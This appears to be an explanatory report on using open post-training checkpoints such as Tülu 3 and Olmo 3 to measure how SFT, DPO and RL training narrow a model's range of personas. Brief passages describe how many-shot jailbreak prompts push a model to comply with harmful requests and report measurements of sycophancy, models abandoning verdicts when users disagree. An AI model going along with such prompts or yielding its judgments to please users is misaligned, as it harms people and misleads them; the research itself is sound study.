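# Using open post-training checkpoints to measure how training narrows a language model's range of characters

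## Open post-training checkpoints and the range of characters a model can play

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model.

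A base model can write as a senator, a teenager or a ship's cook because its training text includes many such people. A finished assistant mostly writes in one polite, orderly voice. To find out whether the model can still produce the other voices after post-training, and which part of post-training made them less common, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different points in training. A stage is one phase of post-training with its own method and data, and a lineage is the chain of checkpoints from one base model to one finished model.

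Few developers publish whole lineages. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface, such as Claude and GPT, from open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, and open-source models, which also come with their training data and code. The OLMo and Tülu models of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are open-source in this sense. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) argue that a release should cover the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency, so that other people can intervene at any point, not only at the end.

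### From continuing text to answering questions

In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The model outputs George W. Bush, followed by the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The prompt could well be the start of a list of officeholders, and the model continued it as one. In a more extreme example, on a slide from a University of Washington course, a base model asked for 2+2 produces "Four", adds that the derivative of four is zero, and moves on to a passage in Chinese about the speed of light.

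A base model has no fixed speaker. The text so far determines who is plausibly talking, and a different opening would have made the same fragment part of a quiz, a eulogy or an angry blog post. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) show a short story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David writes a lukewarm reference. They argue that continuing such a story well requires some model of what Linda and David each believe and want.

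Base models differ in the training they have already had. Ai2's Olmo 3 base model, for example, has been through a midtraining phase of 100 billion tokens, in which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and thinking traces (written-out reasoning) to prepare the model for post-training. A comparison that starts from this base model will miss any narrowing that has already happened.

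*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage post-training recipe, and Olmo 3's main lineages follow the same order. The 2006 prompt can illustrate all three stages, though the training examples below are invented.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. The developer collects prompts $x$ with example answers $y^*$ and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token, by minimising

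$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a token given everything before it. An example might pair the 2006 prompt with the answer "George W. Bush was the president in 2006." Training makes that answer more probable, and since probabilities sum to one, other continuations lose, the list of officeholders among them. If every example comes in the same voice, the model moves towards that voice. If the examples come in fifty voices, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture. How far SFT narrows a model should therefore depend a good deal on who or what wrote the examples.

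Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$). It minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ scales how much a departure from the frozen copy counts. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2. It falls as the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. For the 2006 prompt, the preferred answer might add the dates of Bush's two terms while the rejected one rambles. Whole answers compete here, tone and layout included, so the judge's taste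 matters. For Tülu 3 the judge was mostly another model, GPT-4o, which rated answers for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The formula contains no term for variety: if the judge keeps favouring one manner, that manner gains in pair after pair. (The Tülu 3 version also divides each log-ratio by the length of the answer, to counter a bias towards long ones.)

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does without example answers. The model writes its own, a program checks them, and training maximises

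$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[v(x,y)\right],$$

where $v$ is a fixed positive number if the answer passes the check and zero if it fails. Many versions subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. The typical material is mathematics, or instructions with checkable constraints, but a checker for the 2006 prompt could simply look for Bush's name. A pirate who names Bush earns exactly as much as a courteous adviser who does. In principle, then, RLVR rewards a voice only to the extent that answers in that voice pass more often.

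The last model in the sequence is Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 trained from the same Llama base. In Lambert's example, it answers the 2006 prompt with a full sentence naming Bush and a second one giving his dates in office. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has a companion library of completions from successive stages, with more such before-and-after cases.

### Selection or removal

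Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* that nobody has precisely defined "persona" for language models, and that researchers use it interchangeably with "trait", "role" and "character". They treat a persona as a behavioural disposition, which they specify with a written description and a scoring rubric. Similarly, a persona here is a character, role or set of traits that a model expresses in its answers. A model's default behaviour is what it does when the prompt names no persona or point of view. Its persona range is the set of personas it will take on and sustain when prompted, and its steerability is how faithfully it adopts a persona or viewpoint when told to.

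Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose that pretraining produces a model that can simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They don't claim the idea is original. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes training as teaching a base model to play one particular character.

*The persona selection model* also has a formal version. Pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas, including many rival hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example then acts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would give the example answer gain weight, and hypotheses under which it would do the opposite lose weight. One can write the outcome as a mixture,

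$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_k P(k \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, k),$$

in which $k$ runs over personas. In its purest form, selection changes the weights $P(k \mid x)$ and leaves alone what each persona would write, $P(y \mid x, k)$.

Marks and colleagues hedge this hypothesis. They accept that post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a tool. They expect it to leave a distribution over Assistant personas that the prompt can still shift, and they don't claim that a model always stays in character or that understanding the Assistant explains everything an AI system does. These concessions are sensible, but they make the hypothesis harder to refute. A finished model that plays a villain on request fits it well, but even playing the villain badly wouldn't clearly contradict it.

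Alternatively, post-training may remove characters as well as choose a default. All of a model's personas share one set of weights, so training that makes the Assistant less likely to give cruel answers could also damage the model's ability to write a cruel character in a novel. In the mixture, $P(y \mid x, k)$ itself would change for some $k$, until that persona was no longer recognisable.

Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility that a post-trained model simulates characters as before, but with a "content filter" that blocks certain kinds of output. A filtered character would be missing from the model's answers but might still be present in its internal activations. The paper also reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 is given a request for a poem about cats with no chat formatting, it continues the request as a fragment of a computer file, much as a base model would. This suggests that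 the model can still continue text as it did before post-training. But when Claude Sonnet 4.5 is given the opening of a numbered recipe for anthrax, also without chat formatting, it always changes the subject. This suggests that post-training also affected text outside the Assistant's turns, at least for very dangerous material, though it doesn't show whether the model lost the ability to continue such text or is withholding it.

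An important question is whether post-training teaches models much that is new. *LIMA*, a 2023 paper that Lambert quotes in the lecture, takes the extreme view that models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches them which formats to use. Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood how far any view like this holds, and they expect it to become less accurate as developers put more computation into post-training. In its summary of the post, Anthropic also says it is an open question whether longer and more intensive post-training makes models less persona-like.

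### Three meanings of "narrowing"

People who say that post-training narrows a model may mean that its default has become more concentrated, so that nearly all unprompted answers come from one persona. They may instead mean that its steerability has dropped, so that it takes on other personas less fully or less often when told to. A third possible meaning, and the only one that amounts to removal, is that its persona range has shrunk, so that some character the base model could play no longer appears under any prompt.

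To see the difference between these, suppose a base model and three finished models each write 100 answers under several conditions, and a reader sorts the answers by which character seems to be speaking.

| Answers out of 100 | Base model | Finished model A | Finished model B | Finished model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser, no persona named | 40 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Pirate, no persona named | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
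| Pirate, after a one-line instruction | 99 | 99 | 55 | 0 |
| Pirate, with the best prompt anyone finds | 99 | 99 | 99 | 0 |

Model A's default is far more concentrated than the base model's, but for the pirate character it has lost neither steerability nor range. Model B resists the one-line instruction but can still play the pirate. Model C seems to have lost that ability. A study that measured only unprompted answers would have only the top two rows, in which the three finished models are identical.

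The bottom row is the hard one to fill in, because selection can look like removal. In the persona selection model, the prompt is evidence about which character the model is playing. For example, the instruction "answer as a pirate" might favour the pirate over all other characters by 100,000:1. If the pirate's default share is 1 in 100, the instruction raises its odds from 1:99 to about 1,000:1, so it appears practically every time. If post-training reduces the default share to one in ten million, the same instruction gives odds of about 1:100, and a tester who tries it fifty times will more likely than not never see the pirate. If adding a few pages of pirate dialogue to the prompt then multiplies the odds by another 100,000, they return to about 1,000:1.

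Post-training removed nothing in either case. Marks and colleagues explain many-shot jailbreaks similarly, arguing that a prompt full of examples in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests gives the model overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with everything. So if a one-line instruction fails to produce a persona, that is only weak evidence that the model has lost it, and a serious test has to try stronger prompts. Even if those fail too, a tester can report only that none of the prompts they tried worked.

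A model may fail to play a character because it is unable to, or because it refuses even though it could. Marks and colleagues describe the first case, in which a model attempts a character but portrays it badly. Scoring can easily conflate the two. For example, Lu and colleagues use the label "no role-playing" both for answers that refuse a role and for answers that do not fully take it on.

### Why the two ends of a lineage are not enough

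Someone with endpoint access can query only the finished model, so they have no baseline for measuring change. If they can also query the base model, they may be able to establish that a change took place, but not which training stage caused it. Suppose a steerability score falls from 90 in the base model to 60 in the finished one. SFT may have lowered it by 30 points while DPO and RLVR had no effect, or SFT may have lowered it by 50 and DPO raised it by 20. A developer who wanted to recover the lost points would act differently in each case. Scoring the SFT and DPO checkpoints as well makes it possible to measure the change at each of the three stages separately.

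Open post-training checkpoints still don't explain why a model's range of characters narrows. Each stage changes both the method and the data, and starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a drop at DPO may depend on the particular SFT that preceded it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, raise this problem with earlier work on output diversity, which blamed DPO in story-writing, the reward step in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning without separating each method from its data.

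Researchers can compare several post-training lineages that come from the same base model. Olmo 3 has three suitable ones: Think, Instruct and RL-Zero. Think and Instruct go through the same sequence of methods on different data, so the data is a candidate explanation for any differences between them. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO, so it gives some idea of what reinforcement learning does by itself. The lineages aren't fully independent, because Instruct's SFT stage starts from Think's SFT checkpoint and inherits any loss of range that had already occurred.

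## Choosing a model family: what each release contains and what is missing

To follow a change stage by stage, a researcher needs the weights of the base model and the weights from the end of every stage. To explain the change, they also need the data used at each stage. Most downloadable models lack some of this. Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM come with weights but no training data, so Lambert classes them as open-weight only. NVIDIA releases much of the data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it. Pythia, a fully open 2023 suite from the research group EleutherAI, includes data, code and many checkpoints, but it contains only base models, so there is no post-training to study.

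Public post-training data allow checks that are impossible with weights alone. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training datasets for 13-token sequences that also occur in their test questions. The overlap was 2% or less for nine of their fifteen tests and between 7% and 30% for the other six, which include popular tests of coding and mathematics. The same search would show whether a persona prompt such as "answer as a pirate" already occurs in the SFT data, in which case a good score after SFT may only reflect training on that prompt. Ai2 also describes how the company Goodfire used the data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and then tested fixes.

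Full openness also lets outsiders rerun the training, which nobody outside Meta could do for Llama 3.1. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Google retrained Olmo 3 7B from scratch, through pretraining and mid-training, and matched Ai2's model on held-out metrics.

### Nine releases compared

Nine releases are worth considering. Ai2 made five of them: Tülu 3, Tülu 3.1, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. (Ai2 changed the capitalisation with version 3.) The Swiss AI Initiative made Apertus v1 and v1.5, Hugging Face made SmolLM3, and the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) made K2-Horizon.

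The checkpoint counts below come from *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026), which reports one test of sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's opinion, on 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. The counts include only the checkpoints tested, and in some cases the developer published more. For Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, they cover only post-training. For the other families, they combine pretraining and post-training, so the large numbers for OLMo 2 and SmolLM3 don't mean that those releases include many post-training checkpoints. Sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

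| Release | Sizes | Base model | Public post-training stages | Checkpoints measured | Post-training data public? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Llama 3.1 | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 8B: 12; 70B: 4 | Yes | Meta's pretraining data are closed |
| Tülu 3.1 | 8B | Llama 3.1 | New RLVR stage on top of Tülu 3's DPO checkpoint | None | Yes | One size and one new stage |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Own | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 85; 43; 35; 40 | Yes | One lineage per size |
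| Olmo 3 | 7B, 32B | Own | Think: SFT, DPO, RLVR. Instruct (7B): the same. RL-Zero (7B): RL only | 7B: Think 37, Instruct 11, RL-Zero 22; 32B: Think 21 | Yes | Instruct starts from Think's SFT checkpoint |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32B; 7B for RL-Zero | Olmo 3 base | Instruct: SFT, DPO, RLVR. Think and RL-Zero: longer RL | 32B Instruct: 3 | Yes | One checkpoint per stage for Instruct |
| Apertus v1 | 8B, 70B | Own | SFT, finished model | 33; 10 | Confirm first | Parts of post-training have no public checkpoint |
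| Apertus v1.5 | 8B, 70B | Own | Ends with DPO | 21; 4 | Confirm first | As for v1 |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | Own | SFT, then APO (a variant of DPO) | 134 | Yes | No RL stage; the finished model is a merge of several checkpoints |
| K2-Horizon | 3.7B, 7B | Own | SFT, finished model | 68; 33 | Confirm first | The final stage is only partly visible |

Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 lists Apertus among the fully open models, with public data, code and weights, but that comparison covers base models. Anyone planning a study around the post-training data of Apertus or K2-Horizon should first confirm on the model cards that the data have been released.

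Most available checkpoints come from too early in training for a study of post-training. Huang and Cai took 504 of their 741 checkpoints from pretraining. K2-Horizon 3.7B has 68 checkpoints, but about 53 of them come from before post-training. Studies of character traits show the same imbalance. By Huang and Cai's count, Moskvoretskii and colleagues' work on persona vectors used 32 pretraining or base checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Apertus and only four later ones.

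Model and branch names can also mislead. Ai2 launched Olmo 3 with an Instruct model at 7B only and added a 32B version three weeks later as part of Olmo 3.1, so the model that Huang and Cai list as "OLMo-3 32B Instruct" must be from Olmo 3.1. On Hugging Face, where developers publish these weights, two branch names sometimes lead to identical files. Huang and Cai counted each such pair as one checkpoint. A researcher who misses a duplicate will plot the same model twice and may report that training had no effect between the two points.

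Missing checkpoints make it harder to tell what caused a change. In a K2-Horizon lineage, a drop in the range of characters between the last public checkpoint and the finished model could come from anything IFM did in between. The problem with Apertus v1.5 is the order of its stages. DPO comes last, so nobody can tell from that lineage whether a late change is typical of DPO or of whatever training a developer does last.

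### The three Olmo 3 lineages

Olmo 3 is the only one of the nine releases in which a single developer trained several lineages from one base. The 7B branches are as follows.

```
Base ──┬── Think SFT ──┬── Think DPO ────── Think (RLVR)
       │               │
       │               └── Instruct SFT ─── Instruct DPO ─── Instruct (RLVR)
       │
       └── RL-Zero: separate models for maths, code,
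           instruction-following and broader mixtures
```

Karouzos and colleagues give the sources and approximate sizes of the data.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2.3 million reasoning traces from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 200,000 pairs | 105,000 prompts |
| Instruct | 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 | 260,000 pairs | Same method as Think |
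| RL-Zero | None | None | 105,000 prompts per model |

Think's SFT data contain 2.3 million examples, but every trace comes from one of two teachers, so the data may contain only two writing styles. Instruct's data have more authors and cover more kinds of task, including function calling, in which the model writes a command for another program. If the voices in the SFT data determine how far SFT narrows a model, as one would expect from the loss function, the two datasets should narrow their models by different amounts.

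Lambert explains that the Olmo 3 team built its DPO stage on the "delta learning" hypothesis of Geng and colleagues, which holds that a model can learn a lot from the difference between two answers even when neither is very good. This matters for personas because the model can learn any consistent difference between the preferred and rejected answers, including tone. The two lineages draw on the same pool of DPO prompts, but Instruct's pairs have the thinking mode switched off, and Ai2 added multi-turn conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged.

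Think's RL stage uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest of the group. Ai2 left out the usual penalty for drifting away from a reference model, so the objective doesn't keep the model's voice near that of the DPO checkpoint or push it in a particular direction.

There seem to be at least seven RL-Zero models. Karouzos and colleagues list six: one each for mathematics, code, instruction-following and general tasks, plus longer Olmo 3.1 runs for mathematics and code. Huang and Cai list five, including a "Mix" model that Karouzos and colleagues leave out. The figure of 105,000 prompts per model looks odd because it equals the figure for Think's whole RL set, which covers more than one domain. Counting the prompts in the released datasets would give the exact number.

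After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 resumed the 32B Think model's RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, with extra passes over the same data, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The two 32B Think models therefore differ only in how much RL they received. The extra training changed behaviour noticeably, raising scores by more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of instruction-following. If a persona is weaker in Olmo 3.1 than in Olmo 3, the additional RL is responsible.

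### Instruct does not start from the base

In Olmo 3, Instruct SFT is the second step after the base model, although the layout of most releases suggests it's the first. Ai2 trained the base model on 2.3 million reasoning traces, then trained the resulting checkpoint on the 2.2 million Instruct examples. Huang and Cai call this a warm start, and Ai2 used it for both the 7B and 32B models.

Suppose a steerability score is 90 for the base model, 50 after Think SFT and 70 after Instruct SFT, which starts from the Think SFT checkpoint. Think SFT lowered the score by 40 points, and Instruct SFT raised it by 20. Someone who compared the Instruct SFT model only with the base would see a 20-point loss and wrongly attribute it to the Instruct data. These numbers are invented, but Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern when they measured how varied the models' answers are.

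The comparison between Think and Instruct is also confounded. Instruct SFT is a later point on the same training path as Think SFT, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of different SFT data. After Think SFT, the Think lineage goes straight to DPO, while the Instruct lineage first goes through a second round of SFT. Their DPO stages therefore differ in both the DPO pairs and the starting model, and either could cause a larger drop at Instruct's DPO stage.

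The change from Think SFT to Instruct SFT still cleanly measures what 2.2 million broader examples do to a model that has already specialised in reasoning. Measuring what they would do to a fresh base model requires training the base directly on the Instruct data, which is possible because Ai2 published both the data and the code.

### How much assistant text the base has already seen

RL-Zero goes straight from the base to RL, but it doesn't fully solve these problems because the Olmo 3 base was already trained on instruction data and thinking traces in mid-training. That phase supplies less than 2% of the base's training tokens, after about 6 trillion in ordinary pretraining, but it comes late and its data are concentrated.

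Some evidence suggests that the instructions in Olmo 3's mid-training data changed how the model behaves in conversation. Huang and Cai measured how much more often a model abandons a verdict when the user disagrees than when the user makes a neutral remark. For Olmo 3 7B, the difference was 24 percentage points at the end of ordinary pretraining and 59 after 2,000 steps of mid-training. Huang and Cai are rightly careful about the cause, because the mid-training data differ from the pretraining data in many ways besides the instructions. Instructions in the pretraining mix also don't always have this effect. The mix for Apertus v1 includes instruction-style sources, yet the same measure stayed low in the 8B model until SFT.

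For Olmo 3, the best remedy is to use two baselines. Ai2 published checkpoints from before, during and after mid-training, so a researcher can run the same persona tests on the last checkpoint of ordinary pretraining and on the finished base model. If the earlier checkpoint plays more characters, some of the narrowing happened before post-training began. A poor result from the earlier checkpoint is harder to interpret, because the checkpoint may just be bad at following the test.

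"Base" therefore means something different in each family, and a difference in how much range two families lose between base and finished model may mostly reflect what their developers did before post-training. The problem is worse for Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, because Meta has not published that model's pretraining data and nobody outside the company can say how much assistant text it included.

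### Tülu 3 and the other models built on Llama 3.1

Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1, is not fully open, but Meta published its weights, so several organisations have built assistants on it that can be compared with Tülu 3. At 8B, Huang and Cai compare Tülu 3 with Meta's own Instruct model, Hermes 3 from Nous Research, and a model that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. All four started from the same pretrained weights, so any differences between them come from post-training.

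These siblings help show how general a loss of range is. For example, the Llama 3.1 8B base might stay in character as a cruel boss in 80% of attempts, and Tülu 3 in 20%. If Meta's model and Hermes 3 also manage about 20%, the cause is probably something common to most assistant training. If Hermes 3 manages 75%, training can evidently turn this base into an assistant without losing the character, and the cause is more likely something in Tülu's own data or methods. The staged checkpoints can then show where in Tülu's training the loss occurred.

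Olmo 3's lineages also share a base model, but one team with one house style made all of them. The Llama models come from teams with different aims and tastes, so agreement between them is more informative. It still isn't fully independent evidence, because developers often train on answers from the same few commercial models. Meta also doesn't publish enough for anyone to check how much its data overlap with Tülu's.

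Huang and Cai had no intermediate stages for Meta's model or Hermes 3, so they could study only the finished version of each. A model described as Llama-based may not have been trained directly from a Llama base model. DeepSeek's 70B model, for example, started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's post-training. Treating it as a direct branch from the base would repeat the Olmo 3 Instruct mistake.

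### Matching the release to the question

Tülu 3 8B is the simplest place to start for separating the effects of each stage, because its three stages run in sequence from the base model, with no second SFT stage. OLMo 2 is the natural model to test next, because it has the same three stages at four sizes and its pretraining data are public. A drop at DPO that appears in Tülu 3 8B and 70B and in OLMo 2 from 1B to 32B is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It might still be specific to Ai2, which based OLMo 2's post-training on the Tülu 3 recipe.

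Olmo 3 is the only real option for separating the effects of data from those of method, by comparing Think with Instruct. If the two differ, method alone doesn't determine the outcome. But because of the warm start, the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the data at a given stage and how much to the model that stage started from.

Three comparisons isolate RL. RL-Zero shows the effect of RL alone, and its separate models for mathematics, code and instruction-following show whether the type of reward matters. The two 32B Think models show the effect of longer RL. Tülu 3 and Tülu 3.1 share a DPO checkpoint but differ in the RL stage, where Ai2 replaced PPO (proximal policy optimization) with GRPO and adjusted the settings. A persona researcher will probably want to start with RL-Zero because it gives the largest contrast. But its models are all 7B and never learned to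 be general-purpose assistants, so they are poor evidence of how RL affects a model that already has a consistent voice. Comparing the DPO checkpoint with the finished model in Tülu 3 or Olmo 3 Think is more relevant to that question.

Olmo 3 7B Think is the model to use for following change within a stage. Huang and Cai examined 37 of its post-training checkpoints, including some from within RL and 23 from SFT, which run to about step 43,000. These are enough to tell a sudden loss from a gradual one. A persona that disappears in the earliest SFT checkpoints may have gone because the model learned a new answer format, whereas one that fades steadily throughout SFT looks more like the effect of accumulating examples in another voice. The 32B Think lineage, with 21 checkpoints, allows a check at a larger size. Huang and Cai's three checkpoints from the 32B Instruct lineage can't show change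 within a stage, because there is only one per stage.

Apertus, SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon are better for testing whether a result generalises than for finding it. Because other developers trained them on other data, they provide the check that matters most for a result from Ai2's models. SmolLM3 also offers a lineage without RL, although it ends with a merge, so the finished model isn't simply the product of the last training stage.

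Compute shouldn't determine the choice of model family at 7B or 8B. Huang and Cai's behavioural measurements took about 390 hours on NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or roughly half an hour per checkpoint. But their main readout is the probability of a single word. A study that needs long conversations in character from every checkpoint will need much more compute, and may do better with eight well-chosen checkpoints than with all 37.

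### The supply of new lineages

The field depends heavily on Ai2, and much of the team that built OLMo has left. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers to its superintelligence team*, at least ten former Ai2 staff have gone to Microsoft, among them former chief executive Ali Farhadi and the core of the OLMo team. Several of those named, including Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld, co-wrote the Olmo 3 report.

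Ai2 has continued the Olmo project. In its August newsletter, Ai2 (2026) calls Iz Beltagy the research lead for Olmo. Money doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle. According to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026), the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA awarded the institute $152 million for open AI infrastructure, and the new machines began to come online in May. The clearest statement about Olmo's future is in Wiggers's *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (2026), which describes Ai2's new training software as one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo".

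That software trains mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and Ai2 designed it to scale to around a trillion parameters. Wiggers promises openness about the tools and infrastructure behind each new model, but that may not include checkpoints from every post-training stage. If the next Olmo has close to a trillion parameters, few university groups will be able to run even one of its checkpoints, let alone thirty.

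Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, part of a week of releases announced on 30 November 2026, presents five base language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The suite includes 1,707 intermediate checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training and a final phase that extends the models to longer texts. It has no intermediate checkpoints from post-training. Ai2 shows that even the smallest models can improve at mathematics through further training, but the suite is for studying how base models develop.

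A researcher can still use Olmicro by doing the post-training themselves. They could save a checkpoint every hundred steps, run the same SFT data from several random seeds, or keep the data fixed and swap the method, none of which Ai2's finished lineages allow. They could also post-train checkpoints from before and after mid-training and compare the results to see how much the mid-training data contribute to any narrowing. The drawback is that the models are small. On Ai2's own base-model tests, the average score falls from 56.5 for the largest model to 27.4 for the smallest. A 275-million-parameter model may be unable to stay in character for more than a few sentences even before post-training, which would leave very little range to narrow.

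## Putting base, fine-tuned and reasoning checkpoints to the same test

A checkpoint can fail a persona test because it has lost the persona, but also because it doesn't treat the prompt as a request, picks option A regardless of its content, or is still reasoning when it reaches the token limit. Post-training affects all of these, so scores can change between stages even if the range of characters stays the same.

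Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran into this problem with Olmo 3. They gave the base model text to continue and the post-trained checkpoints chat prompts, and the "evil" persona seemed to get stronger at SFT. They doubt that SFT made the model more evil. They think it more likely that the trait is easier to elicit from a model that has learned to follow instructions.

### Prompt formats

Testers usually set a persona with a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before the conversation. Base models don't reliably follow one, and may continue "You are a ruthless landlord" as if it were the first line of a play. Researchers who want to include base models have tried four formats.

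The simplest format is a plain transcript with "User" or "Assistant" before each turn. Huang and Cai used it for their main results. Base models were trained on many transcripts and can continue one. The drawback for persona work is that if the base model's training data included assistant conversations, the "Assistant" label may bring out the voice that the tester wanted to vary.

A chat template marks the turns with special tokens chosen by the developer. The finished model is normally used with this format, but those tokens may have been rare in the base model's training data. Huang and Cai also applied each lineage's released template to its earlier checkpoints, and the early Olmo 3 7B checkpoints then failed a basic comprehension check. Their evidence that capitulation jumped during Olmo 3's mid-training therefore comes only from prompts with role labels.

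Third-person descriptions contain no instructions, so the model only has to continue the text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and turned each question into the start of a sentence, such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". For the evil persona, they also tried short dialogues and stories. On the Olmo 3 7B base, 72% of the text pairs from descriptions were coherent enough and showed the trait clearly enough to keep, compared with 28% from stories and 14% from dialogues, so testing with dialogues alone would have made the persona seem much weaker.

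The last format is a completion template with worked examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, used a form much like this one, with invented content here:

```
Persona: You are a retired ship's captain.
Situation: You have a free Saturday morning.
Which option would you choose?
A. Help to clean up the harbour
B. Visit an exhibition
Answer with only A or B.
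Answer:
```

The prompt starts with four completed examples, so even a model without instruction training can pick up that it should answer with a single letter. Every checkpoint gets the same text. But a one-letter answer can show only whether the persona shifts the model's choice, not whether the model can talk like a captain for a page.

Third-person descriptions have a similar limit, because writing about a character is easier than speaking as one. For example, a polite assistant may predict that Alex would keep the money but refuse to play Alex.

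### How much the format matters

Huang and Cai measured how far a user's opposing opinion moved each model's verdict on each of 240 short moral stories, once with role labels and once with the chat template, then correlated the two sets of results. In 11 of 17 finished models the correlation was between 0.72 and 0.96, so the verdicts moved most on largely the same stories in both formats. In the other six it ranged from 0.54 for Olmo 3 7B Think down to 0.18 for K2-Horizon 7B. In base models it ranged from −0.01 to 0.89. Retelling the exchange as a narrative about "you" or "Alex" changed the results even more. For the Olmo 3 7B base and finished models, the correlation between the narrative and role-label results was between −0.30 and 0.47.

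The format can also change how large the effect of training seems. The next table uses their results on factual claims. As before, each number is the extra share of verdicts that a model abandoned when the user disagreed.

| Lineage | Role labels: base → finished | Chat template: base → finished |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.26 → 0.49 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.39 → 0.68 | 0.26 → 0.56 |
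| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.25 → 0.29 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.06 → 0.12 | 0.13 → 0.23 |

Post-training appears to have changed the 7B Instruct model twice as much under the chat template as under role labels, although the finished model scores almost the same in both. Nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the base model, whose score differs between the two formats. In the 32B Instruct lineage, the direction flips. Those shifts are small and I wouldn't draw conclusions from them, but someone testing with only one format couldn't have known that.

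Wording matters within a single format too. Zhou and colleagues used one set of prompts to estimate how strongly training had amplified the effect of each persona attribute, such as age or risk tolerance, then used those estimates to predict answers to reworded prompts. In all six model pairs they tested, new estimates from the reworded prompts predicted the answers significantly better. Changing only the worked examples often worsened the predictions less. A tester should therefore write each persona prompt in at least two ways and check that the training stages rank in the same order under each wording.

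The best format depends on which kind of narrowing the tester wants to measure. For default behaviour, a finished model needs its own chat template. Without it, the model may go back to continuing text, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the request for a cat poem, and its default will then look broader than it is. For persona range, the tester should try several formats and count a persona even if it appears in only one of them. For steerability, the format and wording must stay the same at every stage.

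### Screening for comprehension

A checkpoint that fails to show a character in a test may still have it, as a result in Clark's *AntiPaSTO* (2026) illustrates. Clark trains a small add-on meant to push a model towards honesty or dishonesty, then checks whether the model's yes-or-no answers to 1,360 moral dilemmas move the right way. The Olmo 3 7B base scored 0.0, below every later checkpoint. Clark suggests that the base may not have been following the instructions, so the score doesn't establish that it has no honest or dishonest character to bring out. The zero is also ambiguous because the scoring subtracts wrong-way changes from right-way ones and turns any negative total into zero. A model whose answers never moved therefore gets the same score as one whose answers moved mostly the wrong way.

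Other experiments on the same base model make that zero implausible if taken literally. Moskvoretskii and colleagues got the model to write evil text with their descriptions of Alex, and Zhou and colleagues used their completion template to measure its responses to 57 persona attributes.

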